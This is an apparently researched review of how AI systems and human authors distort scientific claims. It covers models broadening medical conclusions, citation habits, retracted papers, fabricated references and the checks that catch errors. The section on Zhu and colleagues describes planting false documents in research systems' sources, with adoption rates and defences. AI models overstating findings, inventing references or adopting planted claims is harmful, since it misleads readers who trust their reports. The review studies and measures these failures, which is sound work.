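For example, one abstract's conclusion was that either of two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. It also specified the young patients' other treatments. LLaMA 3.3 reduced this to the claim that dulaglutide is an effective and safe option for young people with type 2 diabetes.

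The clearest results come from 100 medical abstracts. Twenty already contained a broad conclusion, leaving 80 whose conclusions a model could broaden. The table shows how many it broadened when asked only for a summary and when told not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 (89%) | 73 (91%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 (60%) | 61 (76%) |
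| DeepSeek | 29 (36%) | 67 (84%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 (33%) | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 (28%) | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 (18%) | 8 (10%) |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. Without the request for accuracy, these models narrowed a broad conclusion in only two to five summaries each, so the changes were not random.

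The test looks at the form of a sentence, so these figures are not quotation error rates. Researchers reported that coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. The test counts that as an overgeneralisation, but many medical auditors would accept it. They would be more likely to object to the summary about dulaglutide. The coding was consistent. When a third researcher, who did not know the source of each summary, repeated it for 100 texts, the kappas were between 0.79 and 0.95.

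Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference because odds are not probabilities. If 40% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 76% of the AI summaries did, just under twice the share. The comparison left out the Claude models, which had done best on the abstracts.

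Even so, the experts also had to shorten the articles, and their conclusions were not clearly broader than the originals. This suggests that shortening a text does not by itself force a writer to drop the limits on what it claims. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models learn to drop these limits because the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones, but did not test this either.

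### Newer models

The ten models date from early 2025 or before, and no one seems to have repeated the comparison with the models of late 2026. In a related study, *Generics in science communication* (2026), Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate conclusions such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople rated such unqualified statements as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and the two models rated them higher still. If models associate this form with stronger evidence, that may be one reason they use it so often. The researchers did not ask the models to write summaries, so this explanation is speculative.

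The October 2026 audit by Singha Roy and colleagues showed that full research reports still contain overstatement. Claude Opus 5.5 overstated its conclusions more often in the audit than the two GPT models did, although Claude models had done best in the 2025 test of summaries. A model family's rank on one task is therefore a poor guide to its rank on the other.

### Doubts that a component never passes on

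A medical author who drops a word such as "may" has at least had the chance to read it, whereas a component in an AI system may never receive any sign of the previous component's uncertainty. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that components pass on their decisions but not how close those decisions were. A component that only slightly favors one search query over another sends the same query as one that strongly favors it, so the next component treats the result as more reliable than it is.

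In tests by Shi and colleagues, models were less overconfident in earlier output when they also received a signal of its uncertainty. The researchers propose that components pass on part of a model's internal numerical state, because a single confidence score does not show what the doubt is about. Their paper mainly argues for how such systems should be designed, and it does not measure how often research reports lose a doubt in this way.

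Small losses at each step can add up. If a fact goes through three rewrites and each keeps a qualification 90% of the time, the qualification survives in about 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The citation chains Greenberg studied worked similarly, but each author published a version that later readers could check.

### Would a support test catch the change?

A judge that checks whether a source supports a sentence looks for the sentence's content in the source. It may miss conditions that the sentence leaves out, such as the hospital setting in Porter and Jick's 1980 letter. The lenient judge that Hirsch and colleagues use could well rate the letter as full support for the statement that addiction is rare in patients who receive narcotics. A stricter judge would not, because a finding about some patients does not establish a claim about all of them.

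Gradual changes are especially hard to catch by testing components one at a time. If every component makes a claim slightly less cautious, each comparison may pass even though the finished sentence differs greatly from the web page. A strict check of the report against the page would find the difference, but the backward trace would reach the page without identifying a component at fault.

Judges may also have trouble recognising how strong a claim is. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) treats the strength of a claim and the support for it as separate questions. It mentions a 2023 study in which ChatGPT had particular difficulty classifying causal claims that contained both a condition and a hedge.

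Newer models do much better if the question is specific enough. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) asked six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whether certain research questions had already been studied. Forty of the questions came from newly accepted papers that the models could not have seen in training. The models described 43 earlier papers as answering a question completely or in all but one important respect, and they were wrong about 34 of them.

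That does not mean that the models misdescribe 79% of the papers they cite, because the questions were new. Few earlier papers could have come close, so most claims of a close match were bound to be wrong. A larger set of questions, which Zyskind made by altering ones that published papers had answered, is a better guide. Of the papers that differed in several important respects, three of the models described 18% to 24% as close matches.

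Zyskind then had the models check each paper separately, usually with its full text, and grade how much of the question it answered. They rejected 31 of their 34 wrong claims. On the larger set, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. The models could therefore detect most of their overstatements, but still made them when writing an ordinary answer.

GPT-6 Astra decided which claims were wrong, so these figures measure agreement between models. The result does not depend on Astra agreeing with itself, because the other five models still rejected 25 of their 28 wrong claims about the new questions. But no human experts checked the grades, and all the models could be making the same mistakes.

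## Do AI systems spread errors that are already in print?

When researchers put a single false document among the sources available to AI research systems, an average of 54.7% of the reports adopted its conclusion. Without the document, none did. An audit that only checks citations against their sources would pass a report that accurately repeats a false claim from its source.

### One false document

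Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, ran this experiment on 100 questions from *DeepResearch Bench*. They tested two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models. They counted a report as spreading the error only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it merely mentioned or rejected it. The language model that judged the reports agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of 300 reports.

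The 0% baseline is unsurprising, because the false conclusions were too specific for a system to reach by itself. One was that a chemistry program had a new setting for modelling electric fields, but no such setting exists. Few real web pages would contradict a claim about a setting nobody had heard of. For conclusions like this, the experiment tests whether a system accepts an unconfirmed claim more than how it weighs conflicting evidence.

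The researchers placed the documents where the systems were likely to find them, so 54.7% is not the rate to expect in normal use. In the standard version of the test, which used up to three documents that looked like research papers from prestigious institutions, the systems retrieved at least one of them for 72% to 98% of the questions. They adopted the false conclusion in 51% to 81% of those cases.

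| Condition | Open-source systems (average) | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| In the first search results | 40.5% | – |
| Midway through the research | 44.2% | – |
| Just before writing | 85.5% | – |
| High-authority publisher | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium-authority publisher | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low-authority publisher | 46.2% | 8% |
| Research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
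| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |
| One document | 54.7% | 27% |
| Three documents | 61.0% | 54% |

(Share of reports that adopted the false conclusion.)

Timing made the biggest difference. Zhu and colleagues think a document found early can lose influence as the system gathers other evidence, whereas the system does no more research after finding one just before writing. Exposure may explain part of the gap between the midway and late conditions, because the late documents were always added to the last set of results, while the midway ones appeared only if they matched a search. The early documents were also added directly to the results, so it is fairer to compare the early and late conditions (40.5% against 85.5%).

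The documents' position in the search results hardly mattered. The systems adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the documents were at the top of the list and in 64.5% when they were at the bottom.

Documents styled as research papers were the most persuasive, but they were also longer and more detailed than the social media posts, so the effect may not come from appearance alone. Gemini discounted low-authority publishers much more than the open-source systems did. But it received the documents through its interface for a user's own files, and might have treated pages it found on the web differently.

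Extra documents barely changed the rate in the open-source systems, where it stayed between 58% and 61% with two to five of them. Repetition, which made the amyloid claim in Greenberg's network look well supported, was therefore hardly necessary in these systems. In Gemini, however, going from one document to three doubled the rate, and with 100 questions that difference is too large to attribute to chance.

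The models could recognise these documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five language models, each with web search, all classified it as misleading when asked directly. Because the documents were selected this way, the result doesn't show how often models can spot false documents in general. But the five included the three models used in DeerFlow and WebThinker, so each of those three had rejected the same documents whose conclusions it later adopted in at least half of its reports. Similarly, Zyskind found that models rejected most of their own overstatements when they checked each paper separately.

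### Two defences

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. In one, they instructed it to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources supported it. In the other, a second agent checked the finished report claim by claim, searching for evidence and correcting or removing claims that failed.

| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion (range across three models) |
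|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction | 37–57% |
| Checking agent | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Using both defences worked best for two of the models. For the third, Intern-S1-Pro, the rate was 57% with the instruction alone, 58% with the checking agent alone and 62% with both. These small differences could be chance, but there is no sign that adding a second defence helped.

The checking agent searched the same collection of sources, which still contained the false documents, so it could find them again and take them as confirmation. This makes the test realistic, since nobody can remove every false page from the web before checking a report. The instruction had a related weakness, because up to three documents made the same false claim and a system could easily mistake them for independent sources.

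### Which papers do language models cite?

Outside experiments, a system's errors depend partly on which real papers it chooses. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed sentences containing citations from 1,746 conference papers on language processing, leaving about 64,000 gaps. They gave six models the sentences on either side of each gap and asked them to write a new sentence with as many real references as the original.

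The models generally chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors had chosen for the same kind of citation. The gap was largest when the citation supported a claim and much smaller for critical citations, where two of the models chose less-cited papers than the humans did.

This tendency to cite famous papers may arise partly because a model is more likely to recall a reference correctly if the reference appeared often in its training data. The comparison included only references that matched a record in the database, and between 18% and 60% of the models' references matched none, compared with 13% of the human ones.

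*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) gives some support for this explanation. The real papers that ten models cited had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in the same fields. The two models that invented the most references had the lowest medians, perhaps because they more often tried to recall obscure papers and failed.

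A system that searches doesn't have to rely on memory. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found that one such system's reports cited many recent papers and a substantial number of highly cited ones. It is less clear whether models working from memory favour old or new papers. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes experiments by Algaba and co-authors in which models favoured recent work, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the papers in models' critical citations were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those humans chose.

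In Greenberg's amyloid network, the papers with supportive data had far more citations than those with critical data. Citing a famous paper is not an error, but a system that favoured highly cited papers would probably have found the supportive data and missed the critical data. This is an inference from the two sets of results, and nobody appears to have tested it on that literature.

The models' citations in the gap-filling test were also less often critical than the human ones (11% to 17%, compared with about 19%). Where a human had written a critical sentence, the model wrote a supportive one in 12.5% to 31% of cases, while the reverse happened in only 4% to 8%.

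The result shows that the models lean towards approval. Human authors wrote nearly as many critical citations as supportive ones, so a model guessing at random would have erred about equally in both directions. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search barely changed its tone. The models did not misreport anyone's criticism, because they never saw the critical sentence and were free to choose a different paper. The result therefore differs from Greenberg's citation diversion, although Liu, Chen and colleagues describe it as turning criticism into endorsement.

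### Retracted papers in AI answers

Language models are trained on papers that journals have retracted, often with no mention of the retraction in the training data. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* estimates that 12,229 of 38,422 retracted papers are in one public collection of training texts. The collection contained no mention of the retraction for 115 of the 145 papers checked.

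In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models without web access about 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of public attention. The models described 82%, 84% and 88% of these papers as not retracted. Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, its explanation was usually wrong. The models wrongly described a paper as retracted in only 28 of about 48,800 answers about papers that had not been retracted.

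Many AI tools miss retractions even with web search. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Hammer, 2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers in mid-2025. When asked for an overview of the subject and a list of relevant articles, the tools included the retracted paper without a warning in 13% (Microsoft Copilot) to 53% (SciSpace) of cases. ChatGPT 5 did best overall, answering all five of the study's questions correctly for eight of the 15 papers. The three tools designed for research did not answer all five correctly for any paper.

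MIT Technology Review found a similar problem in June 2025 when it asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers, according to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Elicit used five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, without mentioning the retractions.

A tool can have a low count of answers based on retracted papers because it fails to find those papers, rather than because it is careful. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked three chatbots questions based on 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted work in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. But ChatGPT-4o was also the best at identifying which paper a question was about, so DeepSeek may have failed to find the papers.

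Some systems do detect a retraction if the notice is easy to find. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* describes a test with one retracted paper. OpenAI's and Google's deep-research systems both reported the retraction, which they found in a post on the website Retraction Watch. Undermind, an academic search tool, detected it only when the title in its database included the word "RETRACTED".

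The questions in these tests were directly about retracted papers, often famous ones, so the results do not show how often an ordinary AI report relies on retracted work. Few human authors who cite a retracted paper mention the retraction, so they are a low standard for comparison.

### Fabricated references in published papers

AI errors can also enter the literature that later authors and systems read. The best-known evidence is *Fabricated citations*, an audit that Topaz, Roguin and co-authors published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They checked papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical articles.

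*Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (Practical Neurology, 2026) reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026 (about 3.5 to 36 per 10,000). The number of fabricated references rose from about 4 to 57 per 10,000 papers. Mistaking this second rate for the number of affected papers would overstate the 2026 figure by more than half.

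CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) contains a different slip. Of the 2,810 papers with fabricated references, 2,564 (91%) had one or two, but the article reports this as 91% of 2,564 affected papers.

The audit cannot establish that AI caused the increase. Topaz and co-authors mention careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or poor-quality manuscripts) as possible explanations. They found some patterns typical of paper mills. For example, the same two authors appeared on 11 papers in one surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total. Paper mills may also use language models, so these explanations can overlap.

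Topaz and co-authors' main argument that AI caused the increase is its timing. They expected AI-assisted papers to appear from mid-2024, when the increase became steep, because language models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023 and papers take 100 to 200 days to publish. But 200 days after late 2022 is mid-2023, so the argument works only if most authors took about another year to start using models for their references.

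Zhao and colleagues offer better evidence that AI is involved, because their data go back to 2020. In the four collections they studied, the share of references matching no known title was stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. It tended to rise more in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44 across subfields of the preprint archive arXiv), and papers with more of those signs also had more unmatched references. These are still correlations, but the rise is hard to explain by ordinary carelessness, because that existed before 2023 too.

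Zhao and colleagues estimate that 146,932 invented references entered the four collections in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year. They put the rate in PubMed Central at 0.27% of references in August 2025. Topaz and co-authors' figures for late 2025 imply a rate of about 0.013%, roughly one-twentieth of Zhao's estimate.

This is probably because Topaz and co-authors checked only references with a PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so they could detect one only if the reference carried another paper's identifier. They designed their method to avoid false accusations, and it probably missed most fabricated references.

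Editors and reviewers catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that, in biology preprints later published in journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with nonexistent references at three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the latest conference.

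The damage can be greater in reviews, which other authors cite as summaries of the evidence. Topaz and co-authors found that review articles were 57% more likely to be affected than other papers. In September 2026 a journal retracted a systematic review of small language models in healthcare because 25 of its 35 included studies matched no identifiable publication. The notice, *Retraction* (Khalpey, King and Abraham, 2026), does not explain how this happened. The authors disagreed with the decision to retract the review rather than correct it.

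Invented references are also appearing in Google Scholar, which people use to check references. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there that match no real publication but that other papers already cite. Their own method would accept an invented reference if enough authors had repeated it, because they counted a reference as real when Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title.

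Developers often train models on these open-access papers, so the models could learn the invented references and repeat them. Zhao and colleagues inferred this risk but did not measure it.

### Do users of one model make the same mistakes?

Suppose 100 authors cite the same source, and each has an 8% chance of making a major error. If the errors are independent, about eight will be wrong, and a reader who compares several papers will probably notice the disagreement. If all 100 rely on a model that gives everyone the same answer, there is an 8% chance that all of them are wrong. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, comparing papers would not reveal the error.

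Real cases would fall somewhere in between. If the correlation between any two authors' errors is *r*, then *n* authors provide as much information as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between authors' misquotations is 0.2, 100 authors are equivalent to about five independent ones. The 0.2 is only an illustration, because nobody appears to have measured this correlation among people who use the same model.

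In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, however, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much models agree on what to cite. They gave eleven models random selections of 30 papers from a set of 120 on one machine learning topic and let them cite up to ten. They hid citation counts and replaced the authors' names and the publication years, so the models could not simply pick famous names.

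The 12 most popular papers received 23% to 30% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% if the model had chosen at random. The models also favoured largely the same papers. The correlation between preferences averaged 0.63 to 0.70 for models from different companies, not far below the 0.77 to 0.83 for models from the same company. Dividing the work equally among all eleven models removed only 28% of the excess overlap between their reference lists.

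Eight human experts who chose from the same selections showed no clear shared preference, but one expert completed 41 of the 53 selections, which weakens the comparison. The experts' pooled choices were also statistically indistinguishable from random ones, which could mean that their tastes varied or that they did not choose very carefully. Without the limit of ten citations, models cited most of the 30 papers and also showed no clear preference.

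Thelwall's results come closer to measuring shared errors than findings that models favour the same papers do. All three models wrongly described the same 125 of the 161 retracted papers as not retracted, when about 98 would be expected if their errors were independent. Part of the overlap is probably because some retractions were much better known than others, which would make people's errors overlap too.

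Other results suggest that even a single model does not always repeat its mistakes. When Hammer asked each tool the same questions twice, between 3% and 25% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* also reports that chatbots gave different results when researchers repeated a prompt. Users also ask different questions and correct some of the answers, so the errors they publish would be more independent of one another than the model's own errors.

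Human authors also copy errors from one another, as the repeated misprints in physics references show. If many authors use the same model, their errors could become even less independent, but the measurements so far do not show that this has happened.

Errors from a shared model would probably be harder to trace than errors copied from paper to paper. When authors copy a claim from one another, they often leave a citation path that someone like Greenberg can follow back to its origin. Two authors who got the same error from a model may never have read each other's work, so their papers would look like independent confirmation. Researchers could investigate this using the invented references in Google Scholar. If papers that cite the same invented title had few other references in common and did not cite one another, a shared model would be a more likely source than copying.

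## Which checks have reduced misquotation in medicine?

No published trial appears to have shown that any check reduces quotation errors in medical journals. There is some evidence that journals can reduce bibliographic errors, and studies of systematic reviews suggest that a second reader helps prevent mistakes. Most other recommended remedies are untested. Corrections after publication reach few of the authors who repeat an error, so an effective check before publication would be valuable.

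### What authors and journals have been told to do

Baethge and Jergas end their 2025 review with advice for four groups.

| Group | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Authors | Read the paper. Cite the original instead of a review. Don't quote from abstracts. Put each reference directly after its claim. Avoid "chain references" (apparently several in a row). |
| Editors | Tell authors that quotations will be checked, and spot-check some. Consider author–date references, footnotes, help from AI, and a signed statement that the quotations are correct. |
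| Reviewers | Spot-check quotations. Consider help from AI. |
| Readers | Expect some quotations to be wrong, and spot-check them. |

In 2015 Jergas and Baethge traced many of these ideas to earlier audits. In 1987 auditors proposed putting each reference next to the claim it supports, in 1993 asking authors for a declaration, and in 2000 having authors submit copies of every article they cite. De Lacey and colleagues suggested that journals print a column of misquotations, but Jergas and Baethge thought this might only antagonise authors. They knew of no strong evidence, such as a randomised trial, for any of these measures.

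Some of the advice does address a known cause of error. An author who reads the original avoids copying someone else's distortion of it, though they can still misread it. A reference placed directly after a claim shows a checker which words the source is meant to support. Author–date references might help reviewers, because a specialist who recognises the name and year may realise that the paper can't support the claim, which they couldn't do from a reference number alone.

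The case for limiting the number of references is weaker. Jergas and Baethge list this proposal because authors can keep track of a short list more easily, but the number of references predicts the error rate poorly. Ngatuvai and colleagues repeat a suggestion that a simple checklist would prevent most errors, but this is a prediction rather than a result.

### Does the flat error rate mean that checks fail?

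Baethge and Jergas note that people have repeatedly recommended these remedies without any improvement, and suggest that it may be time to try different ones. Error rates have stayed flat for forty years, which suggests that publishing advice achieves little. This doesn't show that a check fails in the journals that use it, because few journals may have used it.

If a check halved the error rate from 17% to 8.5% and one journal in ten adopted it, the average across all journals would fall only to about 16%, too small a change for the audits to detect. If nearly half of journals adopted it over ten years, the average would fall to about 13%, a decline the audits also could not rule out. Other changes, such as easier copying of references online, could have raised the error rate and hidden the benefit.

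Baethge and Jergas did not compare journals that check quotations with journals that don't, which would be a better test. Better editing could explain why the British edition of the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* had fewer errors than the American one, but so could differences in the authors or in the kinds of article each edition prints.

### Checking the reference list

*Technical editing of articles before they are published in medical journals*, a Cochrane review by Wager and Middleton, is the broadest review of the effects of editing. Technical editing includes proofreading, applying a journal's house style and checking references. Wager and Middleton searched for studies up to 2007 and found 32. More intensive editing was associated with fewer errors in references, and two studies found the same association for instructions to authors.

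These were probably bibliographic errors, since a technical editor can correct a name or page number without reading the source. The evidence is also weak. Only three of the 32 studies were randomised trials. One of those tested whether instructions to authors improved abstracts, not references, and found no difference. A journal that edits more intensively may also have more staff or attract more careful authors, either of which could reduce errors.

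Wager and Middleton also collected 66 surveys of accuracy, in which the median error rate was 38% for bibliographic details and 20% for quotations. Published articles have usually had some technical editing, so these rates largely reflect errors that remain after editing.

The *Canadian Journal of Anaesthesia* asked authors to send a photocopy of the first page of every article they cited. In the editorial *CJA*, Bevan (1997) wrote that the practice had "reduced, but not eliminated" errors. Bevan gave no figures but cited as evidence two articles the journal published in 1995, including a study by Asano and co-authors.

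The first page of an article shows its title, authors and usually its journal, so the photocopies let editors check the bibliographic entry. They might also have prevented some quotation errors. An author who copied a reference from another paper's list would have had to find the article, and an editor who saw an abstract about rats could have questioned a claim about people. But Bevan does not report quotation errors separately. A fall in errors at a single journal could also have had another cause, such as MEDLINE, the database of medical papers, which Bevan says made literature searches simpler.

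The photocopies could not stop authors from leaving out relevant papers. Bevan describes a study by Smith and Goodman in the same issue, which examined 81 reports on treatments for the body's reaction to having a breathing tube inserted. Only two of the reports cited an editorial that Bevan considered authoritative, and two-thirds did not acknowledge the critical points it raised.

Jergas and Baethge think it is unrealistic, at least in the short run, to have authors submit the articles they cite. The Canadian journal's experience suggests that asking for only the first pages is feasible. This would be a weaker check today, because an author can download a first page in seconds without reading the rest.

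Other journals check references but have not tested the effect. Staff at the *Indian Journal of Orthopaedics* cross-check and correct every reference before they formally accept an article, as described in an account of the journal's development, also titled *Indian Journal of Orthopaedics*. Editing and proofing are, according to the account, the most tedious and time-consuming part of publishing apart from peer review.

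### Double data extraction

Better evidence comes from data extraction, the step in a systematic review where reviewers copy each study's methods and results onto a form. Like authors who quote a paper, reviewers can misread the source or leave something out. In double data extraction, two people fill in the form independently and then compare their versions.

People make many errors when they extract data on their own. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an error rate of about 30%, counting even small discrepancies from the correct data. *Web-Based Software Tools for Systematic Literature Review in Medicine* reports that the rate varies widely and has reached 50%. According to *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, one study found errors in 20 of 34 Cochrane reviews, and another found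 error rates of up to 77% for study outcomes.

Experience may not reduce errors much. Two of these articles cite research in which experienced reviewers made about as many errors as less experienced ones. But the team that planned to test the Data Abstraction Assistant found in its own pilot work that less experienced people made more errors.

*Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes an experiment in which Buscemi and co-authors compared two ways of extracting data from the same 30 trials. In one, two people extracted the data independently. In the other, one person extracted the data and another verified it. Independent extraction led to fewer errors (a difference of 21.7%, p = 0.019) but took an average of 49 minutes longer.

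The 21.7% is probably a relative difference, although the article calls it a risk difference, which would mean percentage points. The same passage gives a difference of 52.9% for inaccurate data alone and reports that this could be due to chance, which would be surprising for a gap of 53 percentage points. If the 21.7% is relative and the error rate with verification was 30%, independent extraction would have lowered the rate to about 25%. That fits *A case study of binary outcome data extraction*, which reports that double extraction reduces errors slightly.

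Both methods used two people, so the experiment can't show how much either improves on one person working alone. It does suggest that how the second person works matters. Someone who sees the first person's answer may be inclined to accept it, just as an editor who reads an author's sentence before opening the source may be inclined to accept the sentence. For a more independent check, the editor could ask someone what the source reports on the point before showing them the sentence.

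The errors had little effect on the reviews' conclusions. In six meta-analyses, neither method gave a pooled result that differed significantly from the reference standard. This is less reassuring for quotations, because errors in extracted data can partly cancel out when reviewers average many studies, but averaging can't reduce the error when a reader relies on a single misquoted claim.

### A signed statement

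In *Burden of proof*, Peoples, Østbye and Yan (2023) urged journals to consider requiring a statement on the integrity of the cited literature. In this "Works Cited Statement", authors certify that they have read all their references and represented them accurately, according to The SGEM (2025), an emergency medicine podcast. The researchers also want a standard classification of citation errors, and Yan said the statement could add "an extra layer of quality control" (Duke Kunshan University, *Academics call for action on inaccurate citations*).

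The idea of a signed author statement goes back at least to 1993, when Goldberg and co-authors proposed a declaration. A *BMJ* editorial published with Greenberg's study in 2009 argued that corresponding authors should formally accept responsibility for their references, according to *Journals should police citations* (2009), a note from the European Association of Science Editors. Baethge and Jergas give the signed statement as an example of a change in measures, but their 2015 review had already listed author declarations among existing proposals.

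Peoples and colleagues use conflict-of-interest statements, which journals now routinely require, as a proof of concept for works cited statements. That precedent shows journals can make a new statement standard, but not that it would make quotations more accurate. Authors know about the conflicts they disclose, such as a payment from a drug company, but they may be wrong about what they vouch for in a works cited statement.

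Requiring a signed statement that the cited sources have been read would probably have the most effect on authors who know that they haven't read one. They would have to read it, drop it or sign a false statement. An author who has misread a table would still sign in good faith. An author could also sign in good faith at submission and then attach a reference to the wrong sentence while revising, so journals should ask for the statement with the final version. On a paper with many authors, the person who signs may not have read the sources that colleagues added.

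The statement would also mostly restate an existing duty. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has recently emphasised authors' responsibility for the accuracy of their references, as Arandjelović (2026) notes in *Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction*. Arandjelović proposes that journals spot-check references after provisionally accepting a paper, ask authors for a short note on how their sources support the main claims, and state the consequences of unreliable references. Nobody appears to have tested these proposals, but writing a note takes more thought than signing a statement and gives an editor something specific to check.

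Arandjelović's example is a published commentary on the Enhanced Games, a sports event that allows performance-enhancing drugs. The commentary cites six sources for the claim that the drugs' long-term medical risks are well documented. Arandjelović could not find four of them in Google Scholar, PubMed or the journals they supposedly appeared in. Of the two real sources, one was over 40 years old and the other reported definitive support for only one physical complication of steroid use. An editor who looked up two of the six at random would have had a 93% chance of picking at least one that apparently does not exist.

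### Who has time to check?

Few people check quotations without being asked. Ngatuvai and colleagues cite a survey in which only 4% of published scientists said they regularly check the citations in articles they read. This is a problem for MyCites, a proposed tool described in the same paper, because it would rely on readers to find inaccurate citations and mark them. The mark would stay with the digital article and appear on the misquotation itself, unlike the editor's note on Porter and Jick's letter.

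Peer reviewers could check quotations before publication, but they are usually unpaid and have the rest of the paper to judge. Peoples told The SGEM that it is not reasonable to ask them to read 40, 80 or 150 cited papers. Editors expressed similar doubts about another kind of check when *A survey exploring biomedical editors’ perceptions of editorial interventions* asked them how to get authors to follow reporting guidelines, which set out what an article should include. The 24 editors who replied, of 99 invited, thought that checking this went beyond a reviewer's role. They rated trained staff as potentially the most effective solution but worried about the cost.

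The time spent on data extraction gives a rough idea of how long quotation checks would take. In *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*, one person took a median of 16.4 minutes to extract the data from a trial, and a second took 8.0 minutes to verify it. Checking 75 trials this way took 32.3 hours.

If checking a quotation also took eight minutes, a paper with 40 quotations would need over five hours. A journal that publishes 200 such papers a year would need about 1,070 hours, well over half of a full-time job. Arandjelović suggests checking after provisional acceptance, which would at least avoid spending time on papers the journal rejects.

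A spot check of five quotations would take 40 minutes per paper. At an error rate of 17%, and with independent errors, it would find at least one error in 61% of papers (1 − 0.83^5). But it would directly correct, on average, less than one of the roughly seven errors in a paper with 40 quotations, so most of the benefit would depend on authors correcting the rest. If editors returned every paper in which the spot check found an error, and authors corrected all the remaining errors in those papers, the overall error rate would fall from 17% to about 6%. If authors found only half of the remaining errors, it would fall to about 10%.

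Authors can check their own quotations with the least effort, since they have ideally just read the source, but they are also the least likely to notice their own misreadings. A journal that pays someone else to check gains little, because the checks mostly benefit readers and later authors. In 1997 Bevan argued that a journal's reputation should depend on the accuracy of its citations as well as on how often other papers cite it. Journals would then have a reason to pay for checks, but someone would have to audit the journals regularly.

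A single journal could run a trial of spot checks. Its editors would randomly assign accepted papers to receive a spot check or not, and auditors who did not know which papers had been checked would later judge 20 quotations from each. The trial would need about 37 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 17% to 10%, assuming a modest correlation of 0.05 between errors in the same paper. At eight minutes per quotation, two auditors working independently would need about 400 hours between them, while the spot checks would take about 25.

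## Which checks reduce misquotation by AI systems?

The clearest success so far is in reducing broken links. In an April 2026 experiment, three models that could test their own links cut the share of broken links from between 5% and 16% to under 1%. It is much harder to detect when a working link leads to a page that doesn't support the claim, and a checker tested on medical papers in 2025 caught only about half of the errors. Few checks cover secondary quotations or contrary evidence that a report has left out.

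### Dead links and invented links

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten models and deep-research systems gave when answering 100 research questions. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links did not work, and 3% to 13% had apparently never existed.

To tell dead links from invented ones, Rao and colleagues used a program that requested each page. It counted a link as broken if the server returned an error or did not respond, unless the site had refused access, as publishers often do with automated requests. The program then looked up each broken link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Rao and colleagues classed a broken link as invented if the archive held no copy from any date, since a copy would show that the page had once existed.

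| System | Links | Broken | Apparently invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
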